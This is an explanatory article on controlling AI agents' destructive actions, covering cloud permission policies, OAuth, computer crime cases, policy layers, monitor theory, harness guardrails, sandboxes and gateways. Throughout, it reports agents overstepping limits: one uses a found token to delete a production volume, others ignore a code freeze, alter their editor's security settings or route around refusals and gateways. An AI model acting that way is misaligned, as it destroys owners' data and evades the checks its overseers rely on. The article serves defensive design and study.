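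S3 also lets callers encrypt data with a key that they must supply with every read or write request. An agent could replace a report with a copy encrypted under a key that existed only in its session, and the report would be unreadable once the session ended. AWS has made this less likely. According to its *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), S3 began disabling this kind of encryption by default in April 2026, both for new buckets and for existing buckets in accounts that hold no data encrypted this way.

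Of these routes, the policy itself permits only the replacement of objects, with or without a new key. The others require an existing expiry rule or a permission from another policy. The amended version closes the first gap and adds denials in case somebody grants the agent more later:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Sid": "ReadAndAdd",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
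      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-reports/*" },
    { "Sid": "NoDeletionOrTagging",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteObjectVersion",
                 "s3:PutObjectTagging", "s3:PutObjectVersionTagging"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-reports/*" },
    { "Sid": "NoReplacement",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-reports/*",
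      "Condition": {
        "Bool": { "s3:ObjectCreationOperation": "true" },
        "Null": { "s3:if-none-match": "true" } } },
    { "Sid": "NoBucketSettings",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration", "s3:PutBucketVersioning"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-reports" },
    { "Sid": "NoKeyDeletion",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
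      "Resource": "*" }
  ]
}
```

The statement "NoReplacement" blocks an upload request that would create an object but lacks the If-None-Match header. It tests for object creation because S3 receives large files in parts, and the requests that carry the parts can't include the header. If the agent has to revise reports, the administrator should remove this statement and turn on versioning. The next statement prevents the agent from turning versioning off. The denial for keys has to be in a policy attached to the agent's role, because S3 bucket policies can't contain rules about the key service.

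The shop's administrator still has to read the bucket's existing expiry rules, since no policy will stop those rules from deleting objects. She also has to make sure that the agent can't edit its own policies. The denials apply only to this role, so an agent that found a colleague's AWS credential, as the PocketOS agent found a token, could do whatever the colleague could.

### Telling the agent from its user

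Giving the agent its own role makes these denials possible. Many developers instead let an agent use their own credentials, and then AWS has no obvious way to tell the agent from the developer. AWS partly solves this for agents that connect through its own Model Context Protocol server, which acts with the user's credentials but marks each request so that a policy can test for the mark. In AWS's example, a policy lets agents read S3 buckets but denies them deletion. The developer could still delete things herself. Restricting which tools the agent may use would not have been enough, because the server includes a tool that can run any AWS operation.

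Requests that take another route don't carry the mark. Servers that a company runs itself don't add it, and AWS tells their operators to attach their own labels when the server takes on a role. An agent that can run commands on the developer's computer could also call AWS directly with her credentials, and that request would look like hers.

### Tokens and their scopes

Most online services offer nothing as detailed as AWS's policies. They issue an API token, a long string that works for whoever presents it, and the owner picks its scope from a short menu. Often, as with Railway, the options limit where the token works but not which operations it can perform.

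OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "Log in with Google", lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The application requests one or more scopes, the user agrees, and the service issues a token that carries them. Scopes, such as Gmail's, are labels that the service's designers fixed in advance.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, set out to remove this limit. Also known as RFC 9396, it is a proposed internet standard. Scopes are good enough for a request to read someone's profile, they write, but can't express "read access to directory A and write access to file X". Their solution is to let the application send a structured description of what it wants to do. A shop's customer database could, for instance, accept this:

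```json
{
  "type": "customer_records",
  "actions": ["delete"],
  "identifier": "customer-4471"
}
```

The authorisation server shows the request to the user. If she agrees, the server issues a token limited to what the request describes, and the database's API has to enforce that limit. An agent assigned to remove duplicate customer records could start with a read-only token, submit a list of the duplicates, and receive permission to delete only those records.

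If one description in this format lists several actions and several kinds of data, the token allows every combination. An application that asks to read and delete, and names contacts and photos, can delete both. To read the contacts and delete only the photos, it has to send two descriptions. Lodderstedt and colleagues also let each service define its own terms. A service may define "write" to include deletion, or offer an "admin" privilege that covers everything, and its tokens would then be as broad as before.

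The standard is more than three years old, but many tokens are still all-or-nothing. One reason is that a service can't limit a token to certain operations unless its API checks whether the token permits each one. Abdelwahab says Railway's API has always worked like this: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs" (a mutation is a request that changes something). Customers' scripts rely on this behavior, and a provider that suddenly narrowed its old tokens would probably break many of those scripts.

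The standard also gives applications no way to find out which descriptions a service accepts in a detailed request, so developers must read each service's documentation. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes that services publish this information in a form that programs can read. A service that refuses a request could also return a description of the permission that would have been sufficient, which the application could take to the user. An agent that tried to delete a record with a read-only token could then ask its owner for the specific permission it needed, instead of receiving only an error. An earlier version of the proposal, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), called detailed requests "well positioned" for authorising agents to make changes. Both versions are working drafts that services are not obliged to adopt.

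### United States v. Thomas

The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has separate offences for access and for damage. Several provisions punish people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) punishes anyone who sends a program or command and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization". The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", programs, systems or information, which seems to cover blanking a file as well as deleting it.

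Michael Thomas ran the computer operations of ClickMotive, a company that hosted software and web pages. He had full access to the network, and his duties included deleting data, removing programs and taking systems offline for maintenance. Annoyed that the company had fired a friend, he spent a weekend sabotaging it. According to *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (Costa, 2017), an opinion of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, he among other things deleted 625 files of backup history, ordered the destruction of a virtual machine that made backups, and changed a setting so that remote access would fail after the next restart. Then he left a letter of resignation. The repairs cost more than $130,000.

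A jury convicted him under the damage provision. The judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in custody and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to repay $131,391.21.

On appeal, Thomas argued that his job required him to "damage" the system as the statute defines the term, since even a routine deletion impairs the availability of data. The court accepted this for the sake of argument. Thomas then claimed that someone authorized to cause some damage can't be acting "without authorization" when he causes more. He cited earlier rulings about access, which limit that phrase to people with no right to use the computer at all.

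Costa rejected the comparison. The Act distinguishes people who have no access from people who exceed their access, and courts had read "without authorization" narrowly to preserve that distinction. The damage provision makes no such distinction, and the phrase there describes the damage, not the access. The provision therefore applies when a person had no permission for "that particular act of damage", whatever else he was allowed to do. On Thomas's reading, any employee whose job included deleting a few files could have wiped the whole system without committing this offence.

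The opinion also quotes a hypothetical case by the law professor Orin Kerr, in which an angry programmer deletes his employer's important files. The programmer is entitled to open those files, so his access is lawful, but he can still be guilty of damage. The US Supreme Court sharpened this contrast between access and damage in Van Buren v. United States (2021), when it overturned the conviction of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for money. He was entitled to use the database, so his improper purpose did not make the search a crime of access.

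ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, virtual machines or wiki pages, so the jury had to infer what Thomas was allowed to do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a witness explained that nobody had permission to delete data of value to the company. Costa looked to the "expected norms of intended use", a phrase from an earlier case. Deleting old files benefits the network by freeing storage, but an employer would rarely if ever authorise someone to harm it. Thomas had also put false contact details into the alert system so that his colleagues wouldn't receive warnings, and he told the FBI that he wanted to make his successor's job harder. A permission system that checked only his account and the command would not have detected any of this.

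People with lawful access commit this offence only if they intend the damage. The neighbouring provisions cover reckless and accidental damage, but only if the access was unauthorised. Thomas admitted his motive and gave the commands himself, and the opinion doesn't address deletions that a program carried out without being told to.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar pair of offences. Section 1 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if the person damages nothing. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, hinder access to data or make data unreliable. The person must know that the act is unauthorised and must intend such an effect or be reckless about it. The maximum prison sentence is two years under section 1 and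 ten years under section 3.

British law separates access from damage less cleanly than American law does. Section 17 of the Computer Misuse Act, which defines its terms, counts altering or erasing data as a way of gaining access to it, so a single deletion can be both an access offence and a damage offence. Section 3, the damage offence, also covers some insiders whom the American damage provision does not. An administrator who knows she isn't allowed to run a clean-up script, and runs it anyway without caring what it destroys, can be guilty in the UK even if she didn't intend any harm.

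Section 17 also defines an act as unauthorised if the person doing it has neither the right to decide whether it may be done nor consent to it from someone with that right. An employee with a valid password may therefore have consent to use a database but not to empty it.

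## How does a policy layer differ from identity-based access control?

Most permission systems use identity-based access control, which determines in advance whether an account, role or token may delete at all, rather than whether it may make a particular deletion. A policy layer is a component outside the model that checks each action an agent proposes against rules before the action takes effect. These rules can still depend on who is calling, but also on which volume the agent wants to delete or whether the company has frozen changes that week.

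### Names, roles and attributes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) describes how access control moved beyond lists of names. In the simplest scheme, each object has a list of callers and what each may do. The object's owner decides what to allow before any request arrives, and the decision stands until somebody changes it, so people accumulate permissions as they move between jobs.

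Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles such as "manager" and assigns people to those roles. This is easier to administer, but a role describes a fairly stable position. If permission also depends on a person's location and training, the administrator needs a separate role for each combination, a problem known as "role explosion". A company with three environments, five kinds of agent task and two states of approval could need 30 roles.

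Attribute-based access control checks the attributes of the requester and the object, along with conditions such as the time of day, against a written policy. In an example from Hu and colleagues, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse gains access once the hospital records her department, without a change to the rule. Access lists and role-based control are special cases in which the only attribute is the requester's name or role.

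The guide also separates the policy decision point, which determines whether a request is allowed, from the policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or blocks it. One central decision service can therefore serve many enforcement points. The two parts can also fail separately. A correct decision doesn't protect the database if the request can reach it by another route, and a sound enforcement point will still pass a deletion that the decision point wrongly approved because somebody had labelled a production volume "staging".

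### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every request at one guarded point is older than any of these schemes except the lists. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs. An agent can pose a similar problem without malice, because it composes commands that nobody has reviewed.

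The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required any mechanism that implements it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. He faulted a Honeywell operating system on the last two requirements because it suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program ran on a user's behalf, and because it and its supporting software came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to test exhaustively.

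Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. A sentence in a prompt can't provide this, because nothing forces the model to check each tool call against it. A separate language model that reviewed every call could, but it would fail the third requirement because nobody can test such a model completely.

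The reference monitor depends on identity. Anderson assumed that the system had already identified each user reliably, and left authentication, physical security and the protection of communications outside the concept. A policy layer also has to identify the agent making a call before it can apply that agent's rules.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had a licence to write to files in that directory because it had to update a statistics file there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating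 system checked that the compiler held the licence and let it write the debugging output over the billing records.

The compiler had two authorities, the customer's and Tymshare's, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular write. The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system never checked his rights.

Hardy found the obvious fixes unsatisfactory. The compiler couldn't refuse to write any output to SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever anyone added one. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

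He preferred capabilities, which identify a resource and carry the permission to use it, so a program can't name a file without also showing a right to it. Under this scheme, the customer would have given the compiler a capability for his output file. He couldn't have given it one for the billing file because he didn't have one.

The security company Semgrep's blog post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will make confused deputies more common and recommends a return to capabilities. Capabilities would help when a web page or a colleague steers an agent that holds someone else's credential. An agent with a capability for only one staging volume could not delete the production volume, however badly it misunderstood the task.

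The PocketOS case resembles the Tymshare one less closely, because nobody gave the agent the name of a volume to destroy. It found a token and decided to use it. But Railway's API had the same defect as Tymshare's operating system, since it checked that the authority existed and not what it was for. Capabilities don't entirely solve this problem, because an agent that legitimately holds a capability to delete a volume can still use it at the wrong moment.

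### What a policy layer can take into account

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, set out a detailed model of a policy layer. They work at Redpanda Data, a company that builds one. Their layer stands between an agent's tools and the system behind them, and describes each call as κ = (A, a, o, x, h):

- A is the agent, whose identity comes from the platform and not from anything the agent writes.
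- a is the operation, such as "delete".
- o is the resource.
- x is the complete set of arguments.
- h is trusted information from outside the call, such as the time or the state of a ticket.

Many permission checks use only the first three. The arguments matter for a tool like "run_query", where a SELECT and a DELETE differ only in the text of the command. Outside information matters in a case like Lemkin's code freeze. If the freeze had been a value in h, a rule could have blocked every change to the database regardless of what was in the model's context.

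The layer can permit, deny or defer a call. Deferring a call means holding it until someone outside the agent decides whether it runs. If no decision arrives before a deadline, the layer denies the call. In one sample rule from Millstone and colleagues, changes to a top-priority issue wait up to an hour for the lead engineer on call.

The layer can also alter a call before sending it on, for example by adding a condition to a search or lowering the maximum number of records returned. Altering a deletion is more dangerous. If the layer removed the argument that limits a deletion to duplicate customers, the call would delete every customer. So in the model, the layer may drop an argument from a write only if omitting it leaves the stored value unchanged. Otherwise, it must deny the call.

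### The owner's ceiling

Two parties write the rules in this model. The party responsible for the data writes an owner policy, S, and whoever builds or runs the agent can write an agent policy, P. Every call starts out denied. Only a rule in the owner policy can make it eligible to run, after which either policy can tighten the result to deferral or denial. The credential, C, sets a separate limit. If T(X) stands for everything that X allows, the model requires that

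T(S and P together) ⊆ T(S)

and that anything which actually runs lies in

T(C) ∩ T(S and P together).

Under the first line, the agent policy can restrict what the owner policy allows but cannot add to it. Under the second, the agent can take an action only if both its credential and the policy allow it.

The layer combines restrictions so that adding one can't widen the grant. It takes the strictest result, ranking deny above defer and defer above permit. It joins search conditions with "and", uses the lowest cap on the number of records, and returns only the fields that every list allows. Suppose the owner lets agents list up to 500 customers, with their names and cities. The agent policy limits this agent to customers in Leeds, at most 100 of them, with their names and phone numbers. The agent can then list up to 100 customers in Leeds, by name only. It gets no phone numbers because the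 owner never allowed them. Adding a rule with a cap of 200 or applying the rules in a different order would change nothing.

In Cedar, the policy language that Millstone and colleagues use, a call is allowed if at least one permit matches it and no rule forbids it. A careless permit in the owner policy therefore raises the limit on what every agent it covers may do, and the proof does not protect against this.

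Even for genuine restrictions, the result depends on several conditions:

- Every relevant call must pass through the layer, and the platform must attach the agent's identity. An agent that could drop its own name would also drop its own policy and rise to the owner's ceiling.
- The layer must deny any call that no owner rule permits, and the rules and outside information must not change halfway through a decision.
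- The system behind the layer must treat a joined "and" as "and". In the paper's own tests, a fault in a simulated backend broke this condition, and 65 searches came out broader than they should have.
- When the layer adjusts a number, somebody must have told it which direction is stricter. Lowering the maximum refund is a restriction, but lowering the number of days that a company keeps its backups is not.
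- A deferred call must stay exactly as it was until someone decides, and must run at most once.

The result covers only what an agent is permitted to do, not what it will try to do. Suppose an agent has to delete volumes that no service uses, and a policy hides the production services from it. Every production volume may then look unused, so the agent is more likely to request their deletion, even though the policy gave it no new permissions. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an agent can mistake a filtered view for a complete one.

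### Three deletions with one credential

Suppose a company has a token that can delete any volume in a project, much like the one the PocketOS agent found. The company keeps the token inside its policy layer, out of the agent's reach. The agent's job is to repair the staging environment, and along the way it has created a volume named "test-7". The two policies, in Cedar with the annotations from the paper, might read:

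```
// Owner policy: agents may delete staging volumes
permit (principal,
        action == Action::"delete",
        resource is Volume)
when { resource.environment == "staging" };

// Agent policy: a volume it did not create needs approval
@transform("defer")
@approver("on_call_engineer")
@defer_timeout("3600")
permit (principal,
        action == Action::"delete",
        resource is Volume)
when { resource.created_by != principal };
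```

The second rule begins with "permit", but rules in the agent policy can't make a call eligible. Here, the second rule only defers a deletion that would otherwise be permitted.

| Volume to delete | Credential | Owner policy | Agent policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prod-db", in production | Allows | No permit | Defer | Denied |
| "test-7", in staging, created by the agent | Allows | Permit | No restriction | Runs |
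| "qa-data", in staging, created by a colleague | Allows | Permit | Defer | Waits for an engineer |

For "prod-db", no owner rule matches, so the call stays denied. The agent policy would have deferred it, but the stricter decision applies, so the engineer never receives a request she might approve by mistake. The deletion of "test-7" passes both policies, and the layer sends it on with the token. The layer holds the deletion of "qa-data" until the engineer approves it. If she does so within 3,600 seconds, that exact call runs, and otherwise it lapses. A system that checked only the token would have carried out all three deletions.

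The example works only if the layer gets its facts from a trustworthy source. The agent supplies a volume's identifier, and the layer has to look up the volume's environment and creator in the hosting company's records. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and a rule that relied on the agent's description of the volume would have treated that guess as fact.

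The fact that an agent created a resource is also imperfect evidence that it has the right to destroy it. An agent may have created "test-7", for example, but a colleague may have saved her only copy of some test results there. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats it as a separate decision whether an agent should have authority over a resource it acquires during its work.

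### Would better credentials have been enough?

Companies that sell identity software tend to see the recent losses as failures of identity management. Hewlett (2026), in *How an AI Agent Deleted a Production Database in Nine Seconds*, written for the vendor Saviynt, calls the PocketOS deletion "an AI identity failure". An inventory of tokens would have found the one in the unrelated file, a named owner could have retired it, and a narrower scope would not have allowed the deletion. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) recommends that agents hold as few long-lived credentials as possible. Ideally, a separate program issues a token for each operation, and the token expires within minutes. If such a token had been left in a file, it would have been useless by the time an agent found it.

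The known cases support this view fairly well. Amazon blamed the Cost Explorer outage on a role with overly broad permissions. At Replit, a credential for a separate development database would have kept the agent away from the live records, and Yue's agent could have made its suggestions with read-only access. But the right scope is harder to identify when the token is issued than after a loss, especially for a task that includes some deletion.

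The opposing argument is that a credential can't express the task. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a scope can let an agent make transfers but can't limit it to "transfer $100 to Bob". A detailed authorisation request can include the amount and the recipient, but then each call needs its own permission, and the user ends up confirming every step. The two staging volumes show the same problem. No token issued at the start of the task could have named "test-7", because the volume didn't exist yet. A service could issue a new token once the agent had created the volume, but deciding whether to issue it would itself be a policy check.

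Auth0's guide warns that writing limits such as "refunds under $50" into the names of scopes would produce an "inevitable explosion of scopes". It instead puts the limit in a rule, and an authorisation engine checks the amount in each request against that rule. If the limit is $50, a request to refund $75 fails and the system asks a person. The system issues a token only for a request that passes. Hewlett likewise lists enforcement at run time among the four controls that PocketOS lacked, and wants authorisation checks between agents and the systems they call.

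So the identity vendors also want a check on individual calls, and the disagreement is about what to fix first. Narrow credentials should come first, because they still limit an agent that bypasses the policy layer. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to Railway's API with a token it had found, so a policy layer that covered only its official tools would not have received the call. A policy layer becomes necessary when the right deletion and the wrong one use the same operation on the same kind of resource, as with the two staging volumes.

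### Does attribute-based control already do this?

Someone who has run an attribute-based system may find little new here. Hu and colleagues write that such a system's policies are limited only by the policy language and the available attributes. Environment and creator are attributes of a volume, and Cedar evaluates attributes, so the permit-or-deny part of the three-volume example is attribute-based access control.

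Read literally, the guide's definition leaves less room for rules about a call's arguments. It states that "operations do not have 'attributes'" and treats an operation as one of a fixed set, such as read or delete. A refund amount doesn't describe the requester or the order, and it isn't an environment condition, because the guide defines those as independent of both. But this limitation is mostly a matter of definition. XACML, an older policy language that Hu and colleagues cite as consistent with the approach, has attributes for actions and can attach obligations to a decision.

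Deferral is a larger difference. The guide's definition has two outcomes, grant and deny, whereas deferral requires a system that can hold a call, prevent the agent from changing it, and run it only once if someone approves. The prototype that Millstone and colleagues released only holds the call, and leaves resuming approved calls to the company's private product. The guide does allow for policies that rank other policies and resolve conflicts between them, so an organisation could build the split between owner and agent with existing tools.

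The objection is therefore right that a policy layer is not a new theory of authorisation. The layer applies attribute-based control to every tool call, including its arguments, and allows more possible outcomes. It has the same weaknesses as the older approach, including the need for somebody to label the volumes. If nobody had recorded which ones were in staging, the owner policy in the example would permit no deletions, and an impatient administrator might replace it with a rule that permits them all.

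### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Even with better labels and a richer language, a policy layer cannot enforce some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it when the next one would break a rule. Such a monitor can use the program's past steps and the proposed one, but it has no information about the program's future or about other ways the run might have gone.

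Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, rules under which some bad thing never happens. He derived this from three conditions. The rule must judge each run by itself. If it rejects the beginning of a run, it must reject every continuation, so that no later step can redeem a forbidden one. And it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. If P(σ) means that the rule accepts the run σ, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of that run, the last condition is

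not P(σ) ⇒ there is some i such that not P(σ[..i]).

The rules "never delete a production volume" and "never delete a volume before backing it up" both meet all three conditions. Enforcing the second takes a little memory, because the monitor must track whether each volume is in the state "no backup" or "backed up". A successful backup changes the volume's state to "backed up", and the monitor allows deletion only in that state. Basin and colleagues (2012) classify access rules that depend on history as enforceable.

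The AWS agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A monitor can't enforce a rule that an agent which deletes an environment must eventually recreate it. However long the agent waits, it might still do so later, and stopping it would only ensure that it never did. The owner can instead set a stricter rule that requires the agent to build the replacement first. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of run-time rules for agents, cites earlier work showing that monitors that can hold actions back and release them later can enforce a larger class of rules than those that can only stop a program.

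A rule that no customer may lose access for more than ten minutes fails for a different reason. It is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because, as Schneider notes of a similar rule, the monitor can't stop time from passing.

For questions of authority, purpose is the most important thing a policy layer leaves out. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies Schneider's limits to the guardrails around agents and concludes that they cannot enforce "relational purpose", which depends on comparing different runs. Suppose an agent deletes a log file after reading a web page. Determining whether the deletion came from the task or from an instruction hidden in the page would require knowing what the agent would have done without the page, and the monitor has only the run that took place. Rule writers therefore have to replace "only for the purpose of this task" with facts that a monitor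 can check, such as a list of volumes, their creators or an engineer's approval.

Monitors that run together enforce all their rules at once, and forbidding more never breaks a safety property. This agrees with the result about added restrictions and has the same drawback, since a monitor that blocks every action satisfies every safety property. The rules can also interact in ways their author didn't foresee. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine whose benchmark policy has 24 rules and many exemptions. Before anyone relies on such a policy, a language model tries to write a proof that no permitted sequence of steps reaches a specified bad state, in a form the proof checker Lean can verify. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a permitted sequence that reaches the bad state.

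Such a proof covers only the actions the policy's author described. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, "some obvious and others buried deep" in the system. Similarly, a rule against deletion that names only the delete command misses overwriting and expiry rules.

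## Where in the path of a command is a policy enforced?

An agent's command can reach data by two main routes. For files on the user's computer, the harness hands the command to the operating system, which reads or changes the files. For data in a remote service, the harness sends a tool call over the network to an application, which passes it on to a database. Some companies route these calls through a gateway, a server that receives calls from many agents and forwards them to the tools. An owner can place a check in the harness, the gateway, the operating system or the application, and the information available for a decision differs at each.

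| Place | Information available there | What a check there misses | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the conversation and the text of each tool call | What a command does once it runs | The harness's vendor, with extra rules from the user |
| Gateway | The caller's identity, the tool's name and arguments, and sometimes earlier calls | Requests that take another route, and the current state of the data | A security or operations team |
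| Operating system's sandbox | Each attempt to open, change or remove a file | The purpose of a change, and effects inside remote services | The harness's vendor, and the user who chooses the folders |
| Application or database | The records, their owners and the business rules | What the user asked the agent to do | The developers responsible for the data |

### Guardrails in six coding harnesses

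Zhong and colleagues compared the guardrails of six coding harnesses. Each has built-in tools for jobs such as reading, editing and searching files, and a shell tool that runs any command. The harness's own code performs the built-in operations, so it can check a file's path before touching the file. Shell commands run as separate programs outside those checks. Most harnesses therefore compare each command with a list of patterns to decide whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. Most can also run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files a program can reach.

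| Harness | Built-in edits inside the project | Built-in tools outside the project | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
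| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 | Optional |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside the sandbox. The vendors haven't settled on a common design. Cursor has no default rules for commands and its built-in tools can edit files anywhere, but its sandbox is on by default. Copilot has 122 rules in 5,600 lines of code, and its sandbox is off by default.

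Zhong and colleagues found the harness at least partly at fault in 218 of their 290 reports of file misuse, and the model in 168. Guardrails failed in 147 reports. In 77 of those, the agent used the shell for something that the policy on built-in tools didn't cover or had refused. In 52, a command filter misjudged a command, and in 41 the sandbox didn't suit the work. The researchers also blamed a rigid policy in 130 reports, because it was too loose or too strict for the task. These two counts add up to 277, so at least 59 of the 218 reports involve both a failed guardrail and a rigid policy.

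A strict policy can indirectly lead to data loss if users turn it off to get a task done. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The harness's share is probably lower among accidents in general. People who post on a product's GitHub page are likely to blame that product, and 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness that had not demonstrably harmed anyone. The reports also omit the times when a guardrail worked, because few people report a deletion that was prevented.

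One clear advantage of the harness is that it holds the user's request, so it could in principle compare a deletion with what the user asked for. Claude Code can have a second model, a classifier, make such a judgement. But the harness does not enforce many of the limits people set for an agent. Programmers often write rules in a file that the harness loads into the model's context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Like Lemkin's code freeze, those rules depended on the model following them.

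The harness also tends to run on the same machine and under the same account as the agent's commands. In three of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent with free access to the project changed the editor's security settings. That violates Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness keep its approvals and log in a separate store that the agent can't modify.

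### Why a command's text doesn't reveal its effect

A command filter checks the text of a command before it runs, but the command's effect depends on facts that aren't in the text. The command to run a project's tests, for example, is the same every time, but what it does depends on the test files, which the agent may have just edited. Similarly, the harm done by a command to empty the current folder depends on which folder the agent is in. Any program can also ask the operating system to delete a file, so no list of forbidden commands can cover every way of deleting one.

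More rules can't close this gap completely. If a program runs a calculation that touches no files and then deletes a file, the deletion happens only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could determine, for every program, whether running it would delete a file could therefore also determine whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every calculation.

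A filter could refuse every command it can't judge, but then it would block most tests and builds, so vendors allow familiar commands and accept some risk. A filter still catches an agent's ordinary mistakes with ordinary commands. It is much weaker when a model looks for another way to finish the job after a refusal.

### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox applies its limits where the effect occurs. To open, overwrite or remove a file, a program must go through the kernel, the central part of the operating system. The kernel can block the operation based on the file's location, regardless of how the original command was worded.

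The harnesses in the table use three kinds of sandbox. Docker and Bubblewrap start a program with only the chosen folders visible to it. Landlock, a Linux feature, removes rights from a running program, which can give up more rights later but can't get any back. With all three, somebody has to decide in advance which files the work will need.

It is hard to predict what an agent's commands will need to access. In reported cases, sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offered to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users turned the sandbox off. Zhong and colleagues' filesystem instead pauses when a command first tries to reach a file that no rule covers, and prompts the user for a decision. That decision applies to the file's path for any later command.

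A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside its boundary. An agent that edits a project needs write access to the project's folder, so it can delete the folder's contents. But the boundary would help against the 42% of harm that spread outside the project.

This kind of control does not extend to remote systems. At the kernel level, the PocketOS deletion was a small amount of data sent over a network connection. A sandbox could have stopped it only indirectly, by hiding the file that contained the token or by blocking connections to Railway. An agent that works on services hosted at Railway may well need those connections.

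### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway moves the check off the user's machine. One commercial example is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released for general use in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can set its rules without changing the agent's code.

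The agent connects to the gateway as it would to any Model Context Protocol server. When a tool call arrives, the gateway passes it to a policy engine, which checks it against the rules. The gateway then forwards the call to the tool or refuses it, and the engine logs the decision. The rules are written in Cedar, the language of the three-volume example, or in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a call is allowed only if a "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does, so an engine with no rules denies every call.

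The gateway also omits a tool from the list it gives the agent if the rules would refuse every possible call to that tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026) credits this with "eliminating an entire class of risk", since an agent can't call a tool it was never shown. But AWS acknowledges that enforcement covers only traffic that goes through the gateway. An agent that finds a token elsewhere, as PocketOS's did, can bypass the gateway.

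### A Cedar rule for updates and deletions

Suppose a shop connects its customer database to a gateway under the name "ShopData", with one tool for updating a record and another for deleting one. Its security team wants agents to update customer records but never to delete anything in production:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopData___update_record",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
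)
when { context.input.table == "customers" };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopData___delete_record",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
)
when { context.input.environment == "production" };
```

Line by line, the rules mean the following:

- "permit" starts a rule that can allow a call.
- "principal", with nothing after it, matches every caller. The team could name a role or user here.
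- The "action" line picks out one tool. Its name joins the name of the connection and the name of the tool with three underscores.
- The "resource" line names the gateway by its ARN, Amazon's format for unique identifiers. It doesn't name the database or the record.
- The "when" line adds a condition. "context.input" holds the call's arguments, so this rule applies only if the call names the customers table.
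- "forbid" starts a rule that blocks a call even if another rule permits it. The next three lines work as before, except that the "action" line picks out the deletion tool.
- The last line limits the prohibition to calls whose "environment" argument is "production".

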